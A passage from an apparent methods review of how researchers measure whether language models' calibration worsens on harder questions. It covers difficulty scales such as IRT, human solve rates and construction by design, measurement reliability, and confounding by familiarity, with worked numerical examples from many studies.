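If a model gets half of 200 ordinary questions right, its measured accuracy has a standard error of 3.5 points. LifeEval avoids this error and is unusually precise because it scores each guess by its known probability of success instead of by a single outcome. However, the probabilities come from a life table for one year, which assumes that year's death rates will apply for the rest of a person's life. A model may therefore score lower if it guesses a higher age for a 25-year-old to allow for improvements in medicine.

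A bigger concern is that LifeEval questions are hard for a different reason than exam questions. With a radius of one year, even someone who knew the life tables by heart would usually be wrong, because nobody can predict an individual's death that closely. Exam questions are hard because the solver lacks a fact or makes a mistake in reasoning. Each LifeEval question also includes the radius, which indicates how hard the question is, whereas a question about a date contains no sign that the model will recall the date incorrectly.

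Good calibration on LifeEval may therefore not extend to exam questions. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was 1 point underconfident on LifeEval and had a slope of only 0.180, but it was 39 points overconfident on the logic puzzles. Michael and colleagues accept that LifeEval's unusual features may limit how far its results generalise. They also note that noise in confidence could by itself produce a hard-easy effect, and changing difficulty by construction does not rule this out.

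### Exposure to the life tables

The life tables are public, so they may be in the models' training data. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4, one of the 11 models, look for signs of this in the reasoning given with each answer. It found strong evidence in 22.3% of answers, weak evidence in 26.9% and none in 50.7%.

A well-calibrated model should use what it knows, so knowing the tables is not cheating, but it complicates the comparison between reasoning and chat models. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have the two lowest slopes and also showed the most evidence of recall. Recall can't fully explain the low slopes, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 also has a low slope and showed almost no evidence of recall.

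When the researchers kept only the answers with no evidence of recall, the average slope was 0.728 for chat models and 0.197 for reasoning models, close to the original figures. This is good evidence that memorised tables do not cause the hard-easy effect in most of the chat models. The evidence is much weaker for DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which had only 35 to 45 such answers each. With only 36 answers left, o3's slope rose from 0.189 to 0.412. A model can also use the tables without mentioning them.

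### Longer strings and larger grammars

A program that generates puzzles can make them harder by increasing the amount of reasoning they need. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gave models a grammar and a string of symbols and asked whether the grammar could produce the string. A grammar is a list of replacement rules, such as "S becomes A B" and "A becomes t30". It can produce a string if some sequence of replacements turns the starting symbol S into that string. The test used 200 random grammars with up to 500 rules like "S becomes A B", and strings of up to 50 symbols.

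Accuracy fell to near chance (50%) for all eight models as the grammars and strings grew. It dropped most sharply at string lengths between 5 and 15 symbols, depending on the model. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may handle longer strings. With standard methods, doubling the number of rules doubles the work, while doubling the length of the string multiplies it by eight.

Three other things changed with string length:

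- **Strategy.** The GPT-4.1 models worked through the rules on short strings but increasingly guessed on long ones. The length of their reasoning peaked early, at around 10% of the token limit, and then fell.
- **Bias.** GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini answered "yes" to nearly every 50-symbol string, while GPT-4.1 answered "no" to most strings of any length.
- **The mix of correct answers.** The ratio of "yes" strings to "no" strings varied with length, so Petty and colleagues gave the two classes equal weight in their analysis.

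A study can find a false calibration trend when a model favors one answer and the mix of correct answers changes with string length. Suppose a model always answers "yes" to long strings with 80% confidence. If "yes" is correct for half of them, the model is 30 points overconfident. If "yes" is correct for 70%, it is only 10 points overconfident, although its behavior is the same. Petty and colleagues measured accuracy but not confidence, so a calibration study using their puzzles would need to collect confidence and keep the mix of correct answers equal at every length.

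### More digits and more steps

Multiplication allows a researcher to vary the length of a problem separately from the work it requires. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, defined arithmetic load as:

load = total digits × non-zero digits

The problems 400 × 300 and 473 × 286 both have six digits in total, but their loads are 12 and 36. With typed numerals, the estimated chance that GPT-5.4 would answer correctly fell to 50% at a load of about 69. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors up to a load of 100, so a study limited to that range could not measure differences in difficulty for that model. Gemini's accuracy began to fall only at a load of around 360, which corresponds to multiplying two ten-digit numbers.

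Zeros also allow shortcuts, so changing the load may change the method a model uses. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded using at least ten times as many output tokens as the other models did. Balter and colleagues separately tested whether models could read the numbers in images and audio. The models read them correctly more than 99% of the time, so most of their errors on these inputs came from the calculation.

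*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* warns that failure on a very large problem may reflect a token limit instead of poor reasoning, and keeps its own problems to a few pages. Many models were overconfident on one of its tasks, which removes a run of steps from a proof and asks the model to restore them. Removing more steps would be a natural way to make the task harder, but it would also lengthen the required answer.

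A model's confidence can fall as a problem gains steps and still be poorly calibrated. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) studied a diffusion language model, which can fill in the words of its answer in any order. The model's confidence in its answer fell from about 0.99 on simple additions to about 0.55 on nested operations. Whether that drop was large enough depends on how far accuracy fell.

A larger problem is not always harder. *NOLLI* (Choi, Park et al., 2026) adjusted 15 types of puzzle until Gemini 3 Flash solved about 75% of the easy ones, 50% of the medium ones and 25% of the hard ones. In seven types, the obvious measure of size did not increase from easy to hard. In a puzzle about Korean family terms, the chain of relations shrank from four or five steps to two or three while accuracy fell from 77% to 31%. The hard version had 112 lines of irrelevant dialogue instead of 15, and more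 relations with easily confused names.

Tuning puzzles this way guarantees a difference in difficulty for the reference model, and the same versions were also harder for most other models. But when several features change at once, a calibration trend can't be attributed to any one of them. This is less of a problem with the Sudoku puzzles, because Choi and colleagues kept the grid at 9 × 9 and made the puzzles harder by reducing the number of filled cells from 41 to 33.

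### Clues revealed one at a time

A researcher can make a factual question harder by withholding information. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) uses 243 quiz questions whose clues get easier as they go on. One question begins by describing an artist who cloned a missing object using DNA from a man's great-great-grandnephew, and ends by asking for a Dutch painter's portraits of himself with a bandaged ear. GPT-4o interrupted early and answered "Rodin statues", while a human team waited and correctly answered "Van Gogh self-portraits".

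Each question can be asked at several levels of difficulty with the same correct answer. GPT-4 and GPT-4o stayed below 50% accuracy until they had seen at least 90% of the clues. In live contests against 17 human teams, the models were overconfident early on, when they had little information. People were better at judging when to answer. In a separate survey, on most questions, people were more than 50% likely to interrupt when their answer was correct, compared with less than 45% for the models.

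The way Sung and colleagues produced the clues probably exaggerates the early overconfidence. The question writers could see GPT-3.5's guess and confidence after every sentence. They were told to keep its guess wrong until at least the second-to-last sentence, and encouraged to write clues that drew confident wrong answers. The early clues were therefore chosen partly because they made one model overconfident, and other models may share its mistakes. The comparison with humans is also biased against the models, because the writers did not choose clues for making people overconfident.

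The kind of clue changes along with the number of clues. Models did best when a question named people, places or things closely tied to the answer, and worst when it relied on descriptions or had several plausible answers. If names tend to come late, any trend as clues are added is partly due to the shift from descriptions to names. Showing the same clues in random order would help to separate the effect of the number of clues from the effect of their kind. Michael and colleagues raise the related objection that it is unclear how much each extra piece of context changes the difficulty.

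### More correct answers

A question also becomes easier if more answers count as correct. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, wrote factual questions with one, two, four or six correct answers. For example, a question might ask for one person who won a certain award between two years, and a longer period adds correct answers with almost no change in wording.

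For Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy rose from 48.0% on questions with one correct answer to 61.7% on questions with six. Confidence measured by agreement between samples fell from 51.3% to 35.9%, because the model spread its samples over several correct answers. The calibration gap (confidence minus accuracy) therefore went from +3 points on the hardest questions to −26 on the easiest. About half of this change, which resembles a hard-easy effect, comes from the way agreement measures confidence. The model's stated confidence fell only from 94.8% to 92.3%, so it was overconfident throughout, by 47 points with one correct answer and 31 with six.

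## Checking whether the measures agree and choosing one

Difficulty measures often rank the same questions differently, so a calibration trend on one measure may not appear on another. Researchers usually compare two measures with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

### Human labels and models' results

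*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) compared IRT difficulty with simpler measures on six datasets. They fitted the one-parameter IRT model to each dataset separately, using results for between 4,354 and 5,870 language models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. The simpler measures included school grade, expert ratings, question length, reference answer length and the number of reasoning steps.

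Most of the correlations with IRT difficulty were weak. The strongest did not carry over from one dataset to another:

| Measure | Dataset | Rank correlation with IRT difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | MATH | 0.56 |
| Answer length | MuSR (reasoning about stories) | −0.13 |
| Answer length | MMLU-Pro | −0.28 |
| Reasoning steps | GSM8K | 0.49 |
| Reasoning steps | MATH | −0.08 |

Answer length would therefore give a usable scale on MATH and a slightly reversed one on MMLU-Pro. Grade levels and expert ratings did little better. On ARC, a set of school science questions, all the human measures correlated weakly and positively with IRT difficulty.

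The IRT scale predicted difficulty for Qwen3 models, which were not in the panel. Their accuracy fell steadily from the easiest tenth of the questions to the hardest. But the panel consists of older open models, and many leaderboard entries are modified versions of the same few models. Different questions may be hard for today's strongest models.

The measures disagree in contest mathematics too. *RIDE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fitted IRT to the answers of 35 models on 2,000 questions from the DeepMath dataset. The rank correlation between IRT difficulty and the questions' difficulty labels was 0.34. Kendall's tau was 0.25, which means the two measures agreed on which of two questions was harder a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The labels follow the AoPS standard, but they may not be purely human judgements, because researchers sometimes have a language model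 apply that standard.

Averaging results within each difficulty level should remove much of the noise, yet the correlation between level and average accuracy was only −0.52, so accuracy evidently did not fall steadily from one level to the next. A plot of the calibration gap by level would be hard to read for the same reason.

Two difficulty measures can agree poorly and still both be useful. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) found fairly low correlations between its measures, but the accuracy of Llama 2 70B fell as difficulty rose on every one of them. A plausible measure can also fail to predict how well models do. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) checked the measures it had chosen for 12 datasets and found that most of them predicted performance modestly, but the population of a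 city did not.

### Difficulty for real test-takers

Labels mostly record how hard a question looks, whereas exam results show how many people got it wrong. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used difficulty data from real test-takers, including more than 300 medical students per question for the US medical licensing exam. They showed 21 models each question with its correct answer and asked how difficult it would be for students. Separately, they had the models answer the questions and fitted an IRT model to the results.

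| Exam | Correlation of human difficulty with models' predictions (average) | Correlation of human difficulty with IRT difficulty for models | Hardest third for people: share solved by at least 90% of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 0.13 | 0.13 | 70.4% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.30 | 0.31 | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.29 | 0.30 | 25.5% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.41 | 0.39 | 32.2% |

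The models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.28 with human difficulty. More capable models were not reliably better, since GPT-5 reached 0.34 and the older GPT-4.1 reached 0.44. The models also agreed with each other more than with the test-takers, so agreement among several models is weak evidence that their predictions match human difficulty. Averaging each model's predictions over prompts that described weak, average and strong students raised the overall correlation only to 0.35.

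Li, Chen and colleagues conclude that difficulty estimated from models' actual results matches human difficulty even less well than the models' predictions do. That is true of the best predictors, but averaged over the four exams, both correlations are 0.28. The low IRT figure for the medical exam is partly a ceiling effect. On 75.6% of its questions, at least 90% of the 21 models answered correctly, so at most two failed, which is too few to rank those questions by difficulty. This effect cannot explain why the predictions did equally badly.

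Some word-puzzle questions are easy for people and hard for models. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) used the New York Times Spelling Bee, in which players make words from seven letters. It measured each word's difficulty for people by the share of solvers who found it, using data from 10,000 solvers per puzzle. The correlation between human and model difficulty ranged from 0.28 to 0.42.

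About 91% of people found "data", but 94% of the model configurations missed it. "Papa", "toon" and "ammo" showed the same pattern. Unlike the models, the people could use hints, which probably raised their success rates. A missed word is also an omission rather than a wrong answer, so it has no confidence attached and a calibration study could not use it directly.

Questions that people find hard can also be easy for a model. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, most models did better on puzzles that more people solved. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles for which all three human judgments were wrong. A human solve rate would put all 43 at the hard end of the scale, although this model could solve most of them.

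Some studies have found closer agreement between people and models. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) had language models play students with varied identities and fitted IRT to their answers to mathematics questions. These difficulties separated questions that real students found easy from those they found hard with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.90. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which a varied group of models produced difficulties that correlated highly with human ones. *BRIDGE* links IRT difficulty for models to human completion time and uses this relationship to predict how long people need for new tasks. Because findings differ between studies, agreement has to be measured for the subject and models being studied.

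Which questions are difficult for a model can also change when it reasons for longer. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict GPT-OSS-20B's success on AMC problems from its activations. The correlation between this predicted difficulty and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 when the model reasoned little to about 0.45 when it reasoned a lot. The probes also became less accurate, so noise may account for part of the fall. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), which uses nationwide error rates from the mathematics section of South Korea's university entrance exam, also found that extra computation changed which questions models solved as well as how many.

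### Separating noise from real disagreement

A low correlation may mean that two measures capture different things, or only that one of them is noisy. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in measured difficulty that reflects real differences between questions instead of random error:

reliability = variance of true difficulty / (variance of true difficulty + variance of error)

Suppose the true solve rates of a set of questions average 50% and have a standard deviation of 20 points, so their variance is 0.04. The error variance for a panel of n people is the average of p × (1 − p) / n, where p is a question's true solve rate, which comes to 0.21 / n. The reliability is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.042), or 0.49, with five people per question and 0.85 with 30.

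Random errors limit how well two measures can agree:

highest expected correlation = √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

If the reliabilities are 0.49 and 0.80, two measures of the same thing would correlate at only about 0.63. This limit matters little for the medical exam's human data, which have hardly any random error because 300 students answered each question.

To estimate reliability, a researcher can split the panel at random into two halves, calculate every question's difficulty from each half and correlate the results. If the correlation is r, the reliability of the full panel is approximately 2r / (1 + r). A correlation of 0.6 gives a reliability of 0.75.

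Estimates of question difficulty are usually noisier than estimates of model ability, because studies tend to have more questions than models. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) tested how well IRT recovers known values when language models mark students' answers. The correlation between estimated and known values was above 0.99 for the models' abilities but about 0.90 for the difficulty of marking each answer. The second figure is equivalent to a reliability of 0.80.

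Splitting the panel does not reveal errors that both halves share, such as those caused by a wrong answer key. It also does not reveal the effect of shared conditions, such as the language of the questions. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* reports that when models answered the same MMLU questions in different European languages, the difficulty rankings correlated at only 0.60 to 0.67. An English-only panel could give very consistent results and still miss this dependence on language.

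### How random error weakens a calibration trend

Suppose a model's calibration gap rises by 10 points for each unit of true difficulty, and measured difficulty is true difficulty plus a random error. The slope of a fitted line is the covariance of the gap with measured difficulty, divided by the variance of measured difficulty. An error unrelated to either the gap or true difficulty leaves the covariance unchanged but increases the variance. It follows that:

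measured slope = true slope × reliability

If true difficulty and the error both have a variance of 1, the reliability is 0.5 and the slope halves, from 10 points to 5. The questions with the highest measured difficulty include many that only look hard because of error, and the easy end has the opposite problem. If both quantities also have a normal distribution with a mean of 0, and the true gap is 10 + 10 × difficulty, the study finds:

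| Measured difficulty | Average true difficulty | Gap with no measurement error | Gap the study finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | −10 points | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | +10 points | +10 points |
| +2 | +1 | +30 points | +20 points |

The model is underconfident on the easiest questions, but the study reports that it is well calibrated there.

Comparing the hardest and easiest thirds of the questions loses less, because the difference between them is multiplied by the square root of the reliability. Here it falls from about 22 points to 15.

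A researcher who knows the reliability can correct the measured slope by dividing it by the reliability. For example, a measured slope of 5 points and a reliability of 0.5 give a corrected slope of 10 points. The researcher also has to divide the standard error by the reliability, so the correction does not make the evidence stronger. The correction fails when errors in the difficulty measure are related to the gap, as they are when difficulty is measured by the length of the tested model's own responses.

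### When the scale does not fit the model

Collecting more data does not help if a scale accurately measures difficulty for the wrong solver. Suppose the same model's gap depends only on how difficult the questions are for that model, and that this difficulty has a correlation of 0.28 with human difficulty. Sorting the questions by human difficulty would then reduce the 22-point difference between thirds to about 6 points. With a correlation of 0.13, the difference would be about 3 points, and with no correlation the trend would be flat. If each third had 222 questions, as in the medical exam, and accuracy was near 50%, the random error in the difference would be about 5 points, so the study could easily report that calibration does not change with difficulty.

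*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) found something close to the flat case. Its French trivia questions have difficulty labels from beginner to expert. On the six topics that were hardest for models, the accuracy of five French speakers fell gradually along this scale, while the models stayed close to random guessing at every level. The researchers picked these topics because models did badly on them, so the pattern may be less extreme elsewhere. If a model gave 70% confidence and got 25% right at every level, its calibration trend would be flat even though it was overconfident by 45 points throughout.

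A study may ask whether teachers or doctors can use their own sense of a question's difficulty to spot a model's overconfident answers. A flat trend between human-rated difficulty and overconfidence means they cannot. It does not show that the model is well calibrated on questions that are hard for the model.

### Choosing a measure

The choice of measure depends on whose difficulty the study is about. A measure that needs no answer key can also rate the difficulty of open problems. "Other models" in the table means a panel that excludes the tested model and its close relatives.

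| Measure | Whose difficulty it captures | Needs an answer key? | Independent of the tested model? | Main confound | Study question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human solve rate | The people on the panel | Yes | Yes | Time limits and guessing | Is the model overconfident where this group struggles? |
| Completion time | People who can finish the task | Yes | Yes | Tedious work | Does overconfidence grow on tasks that take people longer? |
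| Player or contest rating | People who attempt the problem | Yes | Yes | Who chooses to attempt it | Does the trend continue among very hard problems? |
| Expert rating or grade level | Solvers as experts imagine them | No | Yes | Having seen the solution | Is the model overconfident on questions that experts expect to be hard? |
| Rubric levels | Solvers facing a particular demand | No | Yes, if another rater applies the rubric | Errors by the rater | Which kinds of demand go with overconfidence? |
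| IRT or EIP | Other models | Yes | Yes | Wrong answer keys | Is the model overconfident where other models fail? |
| Disagreement between the model's samples | The tested model | No | No | Overlap with confidence | Does the model give consistent answers? |
| Disagreement between other models | Other models | No | Yes | Shared wrong answers | Is the model overconfident where other models disagree? |
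| The model's own rating | The tested model, as it judges itself | No | No | Misreading the question | Can the model recognise hard questions? |
| Pairwise comparison by another model | Solvers as that model imagines them | No | Yes | Superficial features | How do open problems compare with solved ones? |
| Activation probe | Whoever supplied the training scores | Not for new questions | No, if it reads the tested model | Unfamiliar kinds of question | Does the model encode difficulty that its confidence ignores? |
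| Reference-answer length | Someone writing out the solution | Yes | Yes | Writing style | Does the gap grow with the length of the solution? |
| The model's response length | The tested model on one attempt | No | No | Failed attempts run longer | Does length help detect errors? |
| Other models' response length | Other models | No | Yes | Wordiness and token limits | Is the model overconfident where others write more? |
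| Difficulty by construction | Solvers affected by the chosen feature | Usually built in | Yes, unless tuned on that model | Other features that change too | Does this feature cause overconfidence? |

To test whether a model's calibration generally worsens on harder questions, IRT difficulty estimated from other models' answers is usually the best main scale. Benchmark labels are easier to obtain but, as Sun and colleagues note, they mainly reflect difficulty as people perceive it. Human solve rates are a good second scale because their errors mostly have different causes from errors in the IRT estimates. If the trend appears on both scales, a quirk of the model panel is an unlikely explanation, although a wrong answer key could still affect both. If the trend appears on only one scale, researchers should report both results and limit their claim to that kind of difficulty.

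Researchers should choose the scale before they look at the model's confidence, because trying several and keeping the one with the steepest trend would exaggerate the result. They can first use a separate set of questions to check that the tested model's accuracy falls as the scale's difficulty rating rises. If accuracy stays the same across the scale, the scale does not measure difficulty for that model.

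## Separating difficulty from familiarity

Hard questions are often about less familiar things, so a calibration gap that seems to grow with difficulty may really grow with unfamiliarity. A model recalls a fact more reliably if the fact appeared often in its training data, so familiarity with the right answer raises accuracy. But familiarity with a wrong answer can raise confidence in the error. For example, texts mention Australia together with Sydney far more often than with Canberra, so a model that fails to recall Australia's capital may answer "Sydney" with high confidence.

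Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a mechanism that could produce such errors. Researchers found a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that makes the model decline questions by default. A well-known name, such as Michael Jordan, activates a "known entity" feature that suppresses this circuit, and the model answers. The feature can also activate when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person, and the model then makes up an answer. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) reports that artificially changing such features can make a model refuse questions about known entities or invent facts about unknown ones. Both results concern whether a model answers, so a link to its confidence is plausible but unproven.

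Recognising a name is also different from knowing facts about the person. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tested an internal signal based on how widely a model's activity spreads across its units. The signal could identify athletes who were absent from the model's training data, but it poorly predicted whether the model's statements about famous athletes were true.

### Popularity and co-occurrence

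Researchers rarely have access to a model's training data, so they estimate familiarity from public sources. *Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) uses two counts from Wikipedia. *Popularity* is the number of language editions with a page on a person, place or work. *Co-occurrence* is the number of articles that mention both the question's subject and its answer.

They asked six models for the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. Confidence was the average probability of the answer's tokens. The results for ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) were:

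| Dataset | Questions | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | 10,964 | 94.2% | 98.6% | +4 points |
| Songs | 2,157 | 71.9% | 94.7% | +23 points |
| Basketball | 13,309 | 35.0% | 79.1% | +44 points |

This comparison can't separate difficulty from familiarity. The gap grows as accuracy falls, which looks like a hard-easy effect, but the films are also better known than the songs, and the songs slightly better known than the players.

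Ni and colleagues computed partial correlations within each dataset, which measure how two quantities move together after removing the influence of others. They converted every quantity to ranks, used a linear fit to predict the two ranks of interest from the other popularity measures, and correlated what the fits left unexplained. The table shows the results for co-occurrence.

| Dataset | Right answer's co-occurrence and accuracy: ChatGPT | Same, other models | Wrong answer's co-occurrence and confidence: ChatGPT | Same, other models |
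|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | 0.08 | 0.22 to 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.27 |
| Songs | 0.26 | 0.21 to 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.14 to 0.46 |
| Basketball | 0.25 | 0.07 to 0.14 | 0.04 | −0.10 to −0.02 |

For films and songs, models were more often right when the correct answer frequently appeared alongside the subject. They were also more confident in wrong answers that frequently appeared alongside it. This effect on confidence was absent for basketball players, perhaps because few articles mention a player together with any particular city.

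The evidence that wrong answers are unusually popular is more mixed. When ChatGPT got a basketball player's birthplace wrong, the city it named had a median popularity of 186, compared with 75 for the correct city. For songs the medians were 39 and 31.5. For films the pattern reversed, with a median of 5 for the wrong director and 21 for the right one. Among the other five models, the wrong answer was more popular than the right one in 69% to 79% of errors on players, but in only 44% to 64% of errors on films and songs. Naming a big city is a sensible guess because many players come from big cities, but it becomes a calibration problem when the model gives the guess high confidence.

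### What popularity adds to calibration

Ni and colleagues also trained a small neural network that used the model's confidence and the popularity measures to estimate the chance that an answer was correct. On answers held back from training, ECE fell from 0.356 to 0.050, and average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254.

Popularity accounts for little of the fall in ECE. A network of the same design given only the model's confidence reached an ECE of 0.052, because most of the miscalibration was general overconfidence that a simple rescaling could fix. Adding co-occurrence mainly improved discrimination, raising the AUROC from 0.840 to 0.877. These figures come from samples in which the researchers had balanced right and wrong answers where accuracy was very high or low. With the original proportions, adding co-occurrence made ECE slightly worse (0.041 instead of 0.031) but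 still raised the AUROC from 0.835 to 0.876.

The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. Wikipedia is only a proxy for training data, and correlations don't prove that popularity causes overconfidence. Each question asks for a single fact, so the results may not extend to reasoning.

Newer models can still be badly overconfident on unfamiliar material. *MSQA* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of culturally specific questions, found that most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when their stated confidence exceeded 90%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model overall, had an ECE of 0.391. These questions may be hard for other reasons, so the result does not isolate the effect of familiarity.

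### Popular wrong options

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) studied the same problem with 12,210 multiple-choice questions and 22 open models. As the popularity of the option a model chose rose from low to high, average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 while accuracy fell from 0.45 to 0.03. This pattern comes largely from how the researchers built the questions, so it is not strong evidence that popular wrong answers cause overconfidence.

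For each question, GPT-4o wrote 20 wrong answers, and the researchers scored their popularity by Wikipedia page views. They then made several versions of the question with the same right answer and different wrong options. The accuracy figures come from the Popular Trap version, in which all three wrong options are more popular than the right one. The researchers scaled popularity so that the most popular option in each question scores 1, and "high" means above 0.7.

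Suppose the wrong options have popularity scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 and the right answer scores 0.3. A model that picks at random will be wrong every time it chooses a "high" option and right every time it chooses a "low" one. Accuracy near zero for popular choices is therefore almost guaranteed, whether or not the model favors popular options. Accuracy also doesn't fall steadily as popularity increases. In one of the four source datasets, it rose from 46% for low popularity to 57% for medium before falling to 4% for high.

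Comparing versions of the same question is a fairer test. Averaged over the 22 models and four datasets, accuracy was 43.8% in the Popular Trap and 43.3% in a version designed to make the right answer the most popular option. Popular wrong options did not lower accuracy overall, possibly because some were famous but easy to rule out. They did seem to mislead two stronger models tested on 874 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 58.7% in the trap and 67.3% in the reverse version, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.4% and 64.6%.

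The study offers little evidence that popularity raises confidence. On the largest dataset, with wrong options drawn at random, the correlation between a model's confidence and the popularity of its choice ranged from −0.12 to +0.05. In the Popular Trap, the correlation was negative for 21 of the 22 models. Together with the weak results for basketball players, these correlations suggest that how often an answer appears with the subject matters more than how famous the answer is.

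### A false trend and a hidden one

Familiarity can make calibration appear to vary with difficulty even when difficulty has no effect. Suppose a model is overconfident by 5 percentage points on familiar questions and 25 on unfamiliar ones, regardless of difficulty. If 80% of the easy questions are familiar but only 20% of the hard ones are, the model will be overconfident by an average of 9 points on easy questions and 21 on hard ones.

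| Questions | Gap on familiar questions | Gap on unfamiliar questions | Share familiar | Pooled gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | +5 points | +25 points | 80% | +9 points |
| Hard | +5 points | +25 points | 20% | +21 points |

The pooled gap on easy questions is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 25 = 9 points, and on hard ones it is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 25 = 21 points. Overconfidence more than doubles on the hard questions only because more of them are unfamiliar. A study that reports only the pooled gaps would not show this.

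A real trend can also be hidden if the hard questions are more familiar than the easy ones. This could happen if a researcher writes new easy questions but takes the hard ones from famous olympiads, whose solutions are widely available online. If 20% of the easy questions and 80% of the hard ones are familiar, the combined results could hide the effect of difficulty even if it adds 12 points of overconfidence among both familiar and unfamiliar questions.

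| Questions | Gap on familiar questions | Gap on unfamiliar questions | Share familiar | Pooled gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | +5 points | +25 points | 20% | +21 points |
| Hard | +17 points | +37 points | 80% | +21 points |

The pooled gap is 21 points at both levels, so the study would wrongly report that difficulty makes no difference.

### Matching and stratifying

*Stratifying* means calculating the trend separately for familiar and unfamiliar questions. A researcher can then average the two groups' results into a single figure, using the same weights at every difficulty. With equal weights, the gap in the first example is 15 points on both easy and hard questions, so the false trend disappears. In the second example, the gap rises from 15 to 27 points, recovering the 12-point increase that was hidden.

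Stratifying by familiarity makes the estimate less precise. With 100 easy and 100 hard questions and accuracy near 50%, the pooled difference between hard and easy has a standard error of about 7 points. If each familiarity group has 80 questions at one difficulty level and 20 at the other, the stratified difference has a standard error of about 9 points. Restoring the original precision would take about 56% more questions.

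*Matching* pairs each hard question with an easy one of similar familiarity and drops the rest. The same 200 questions yield only 20 familiar pairs and 20 unfamiliar pairs, so 120 questions go unused and the standard error rises to about 11 points. Matching is more useful than stratifying into two groups when familiarity is a continuous count, because hard and easy questions in the same group can still differ greatly in familiarity. In the "familiar" group, for example, hard questions might average 50 co-occurrences and easy ones 5,000. However, the matched questions may be unusual, since hard but familiar questions and easy but unfamiliar ones are rare in many subjects.

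*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) shows how much stratifying can change a result. The study used 200 factual questions, half about very famous subjects and half about obscure ones, with fame measured by Wikipedia page views. The correlation between fame and stated confidence was 0.305 across all the questions but −0.005 among those about obscure subjects. Models tended to state a confidence of 5 out of 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones, and did not adjust it more finely within either group.

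On obscure subjects, a model's confidence still correlated with whether it had known the fact beforehand, but only at 0.134. Across all questions, the confidence of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick correlated more strongly with the subject's fame than with prior knowledge, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's correlated about equally with both. The models rated their confidence after seeing a document with a wrong answer, so these correlations might differ for questions asked without one.

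### Partial correlation

A partial correlation uses every question and doesn't require dividing them into groups. If r(d, g) is the correlation between difficulty and the gap on each question, and u stands for unfamiliarity, then:

partial correlation = (r(d, g) − r(d, u) × r(g, u)) / √((1 − r(d, u)²) × (1 − r(g, u)²))

A single question's gap is confidence minus 1 if the answer is right, or just confidence if it is wrong. In the false-trend example, with accuracy near 50%, the gap correlates at about 0.12 with difficulty and about 0.2 with unfamiliarity, and difficulty and unfamiliarity correlate at 0.6. The numerator of the partial correlation between difficulty and the gap, controlling for unfamiliarity, is 0.12 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0, so the partial correlation correctly shows no effect of difficulty.

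This adjustment is only as good as the familiarity measure. If a measure such as page views or co-occurrence has a reliability of 0.5, both correlations with unfamiliarity shrink by a factor of √0.5, to about 0.42 and 0.14. The partial correlation is then 0.07 instead of zero, so more than half of the false trend remains. Stratifying or matching on a noisy measure has the same problem.

Partial correlation also assumes that the relationships are roughly linear, or that they steadily rise or fall if the researcher uses ranks. It will miss an effect of difficulty that exists only for unfamiliar questions, which fitting separate trends for familiar and unfamiliar questions would reveal. A reader also can't tell from a partial correlation of 0.1 how many points of overconfidence difficulty adds, so a full analysis usually estimates the effect by regression.

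### Fresh and fictional questions

Instead of adjusting for familiarity, a researcher can try to make all questions equally unfamiliar by writing them after a model's training data ends. These questions cannot have appeared in that data, but they may concern a familiar subject or closely resemble an older question. They also stop being new when developers train the next model.

Invented facts make it easier to vary difficulty while holding familiarity constant. If every brellin has three tovs, working out how many tovs four brellins have takes one multiplication. Adding that every tov has five nacks, and asking how many nacks four brellins have, makes it two multiplications (the answer is 60), and the words are just as unfamiliar. If the calibration gap is larger on the second question, familiarity with the subject is unlikely to be the cause.

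Some details from fiction are familiar, such as Sherlock Holmes's address. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) separates well-known fictional entities, which probably appear in training data, from synthetic ones built to avoid prior exposure.

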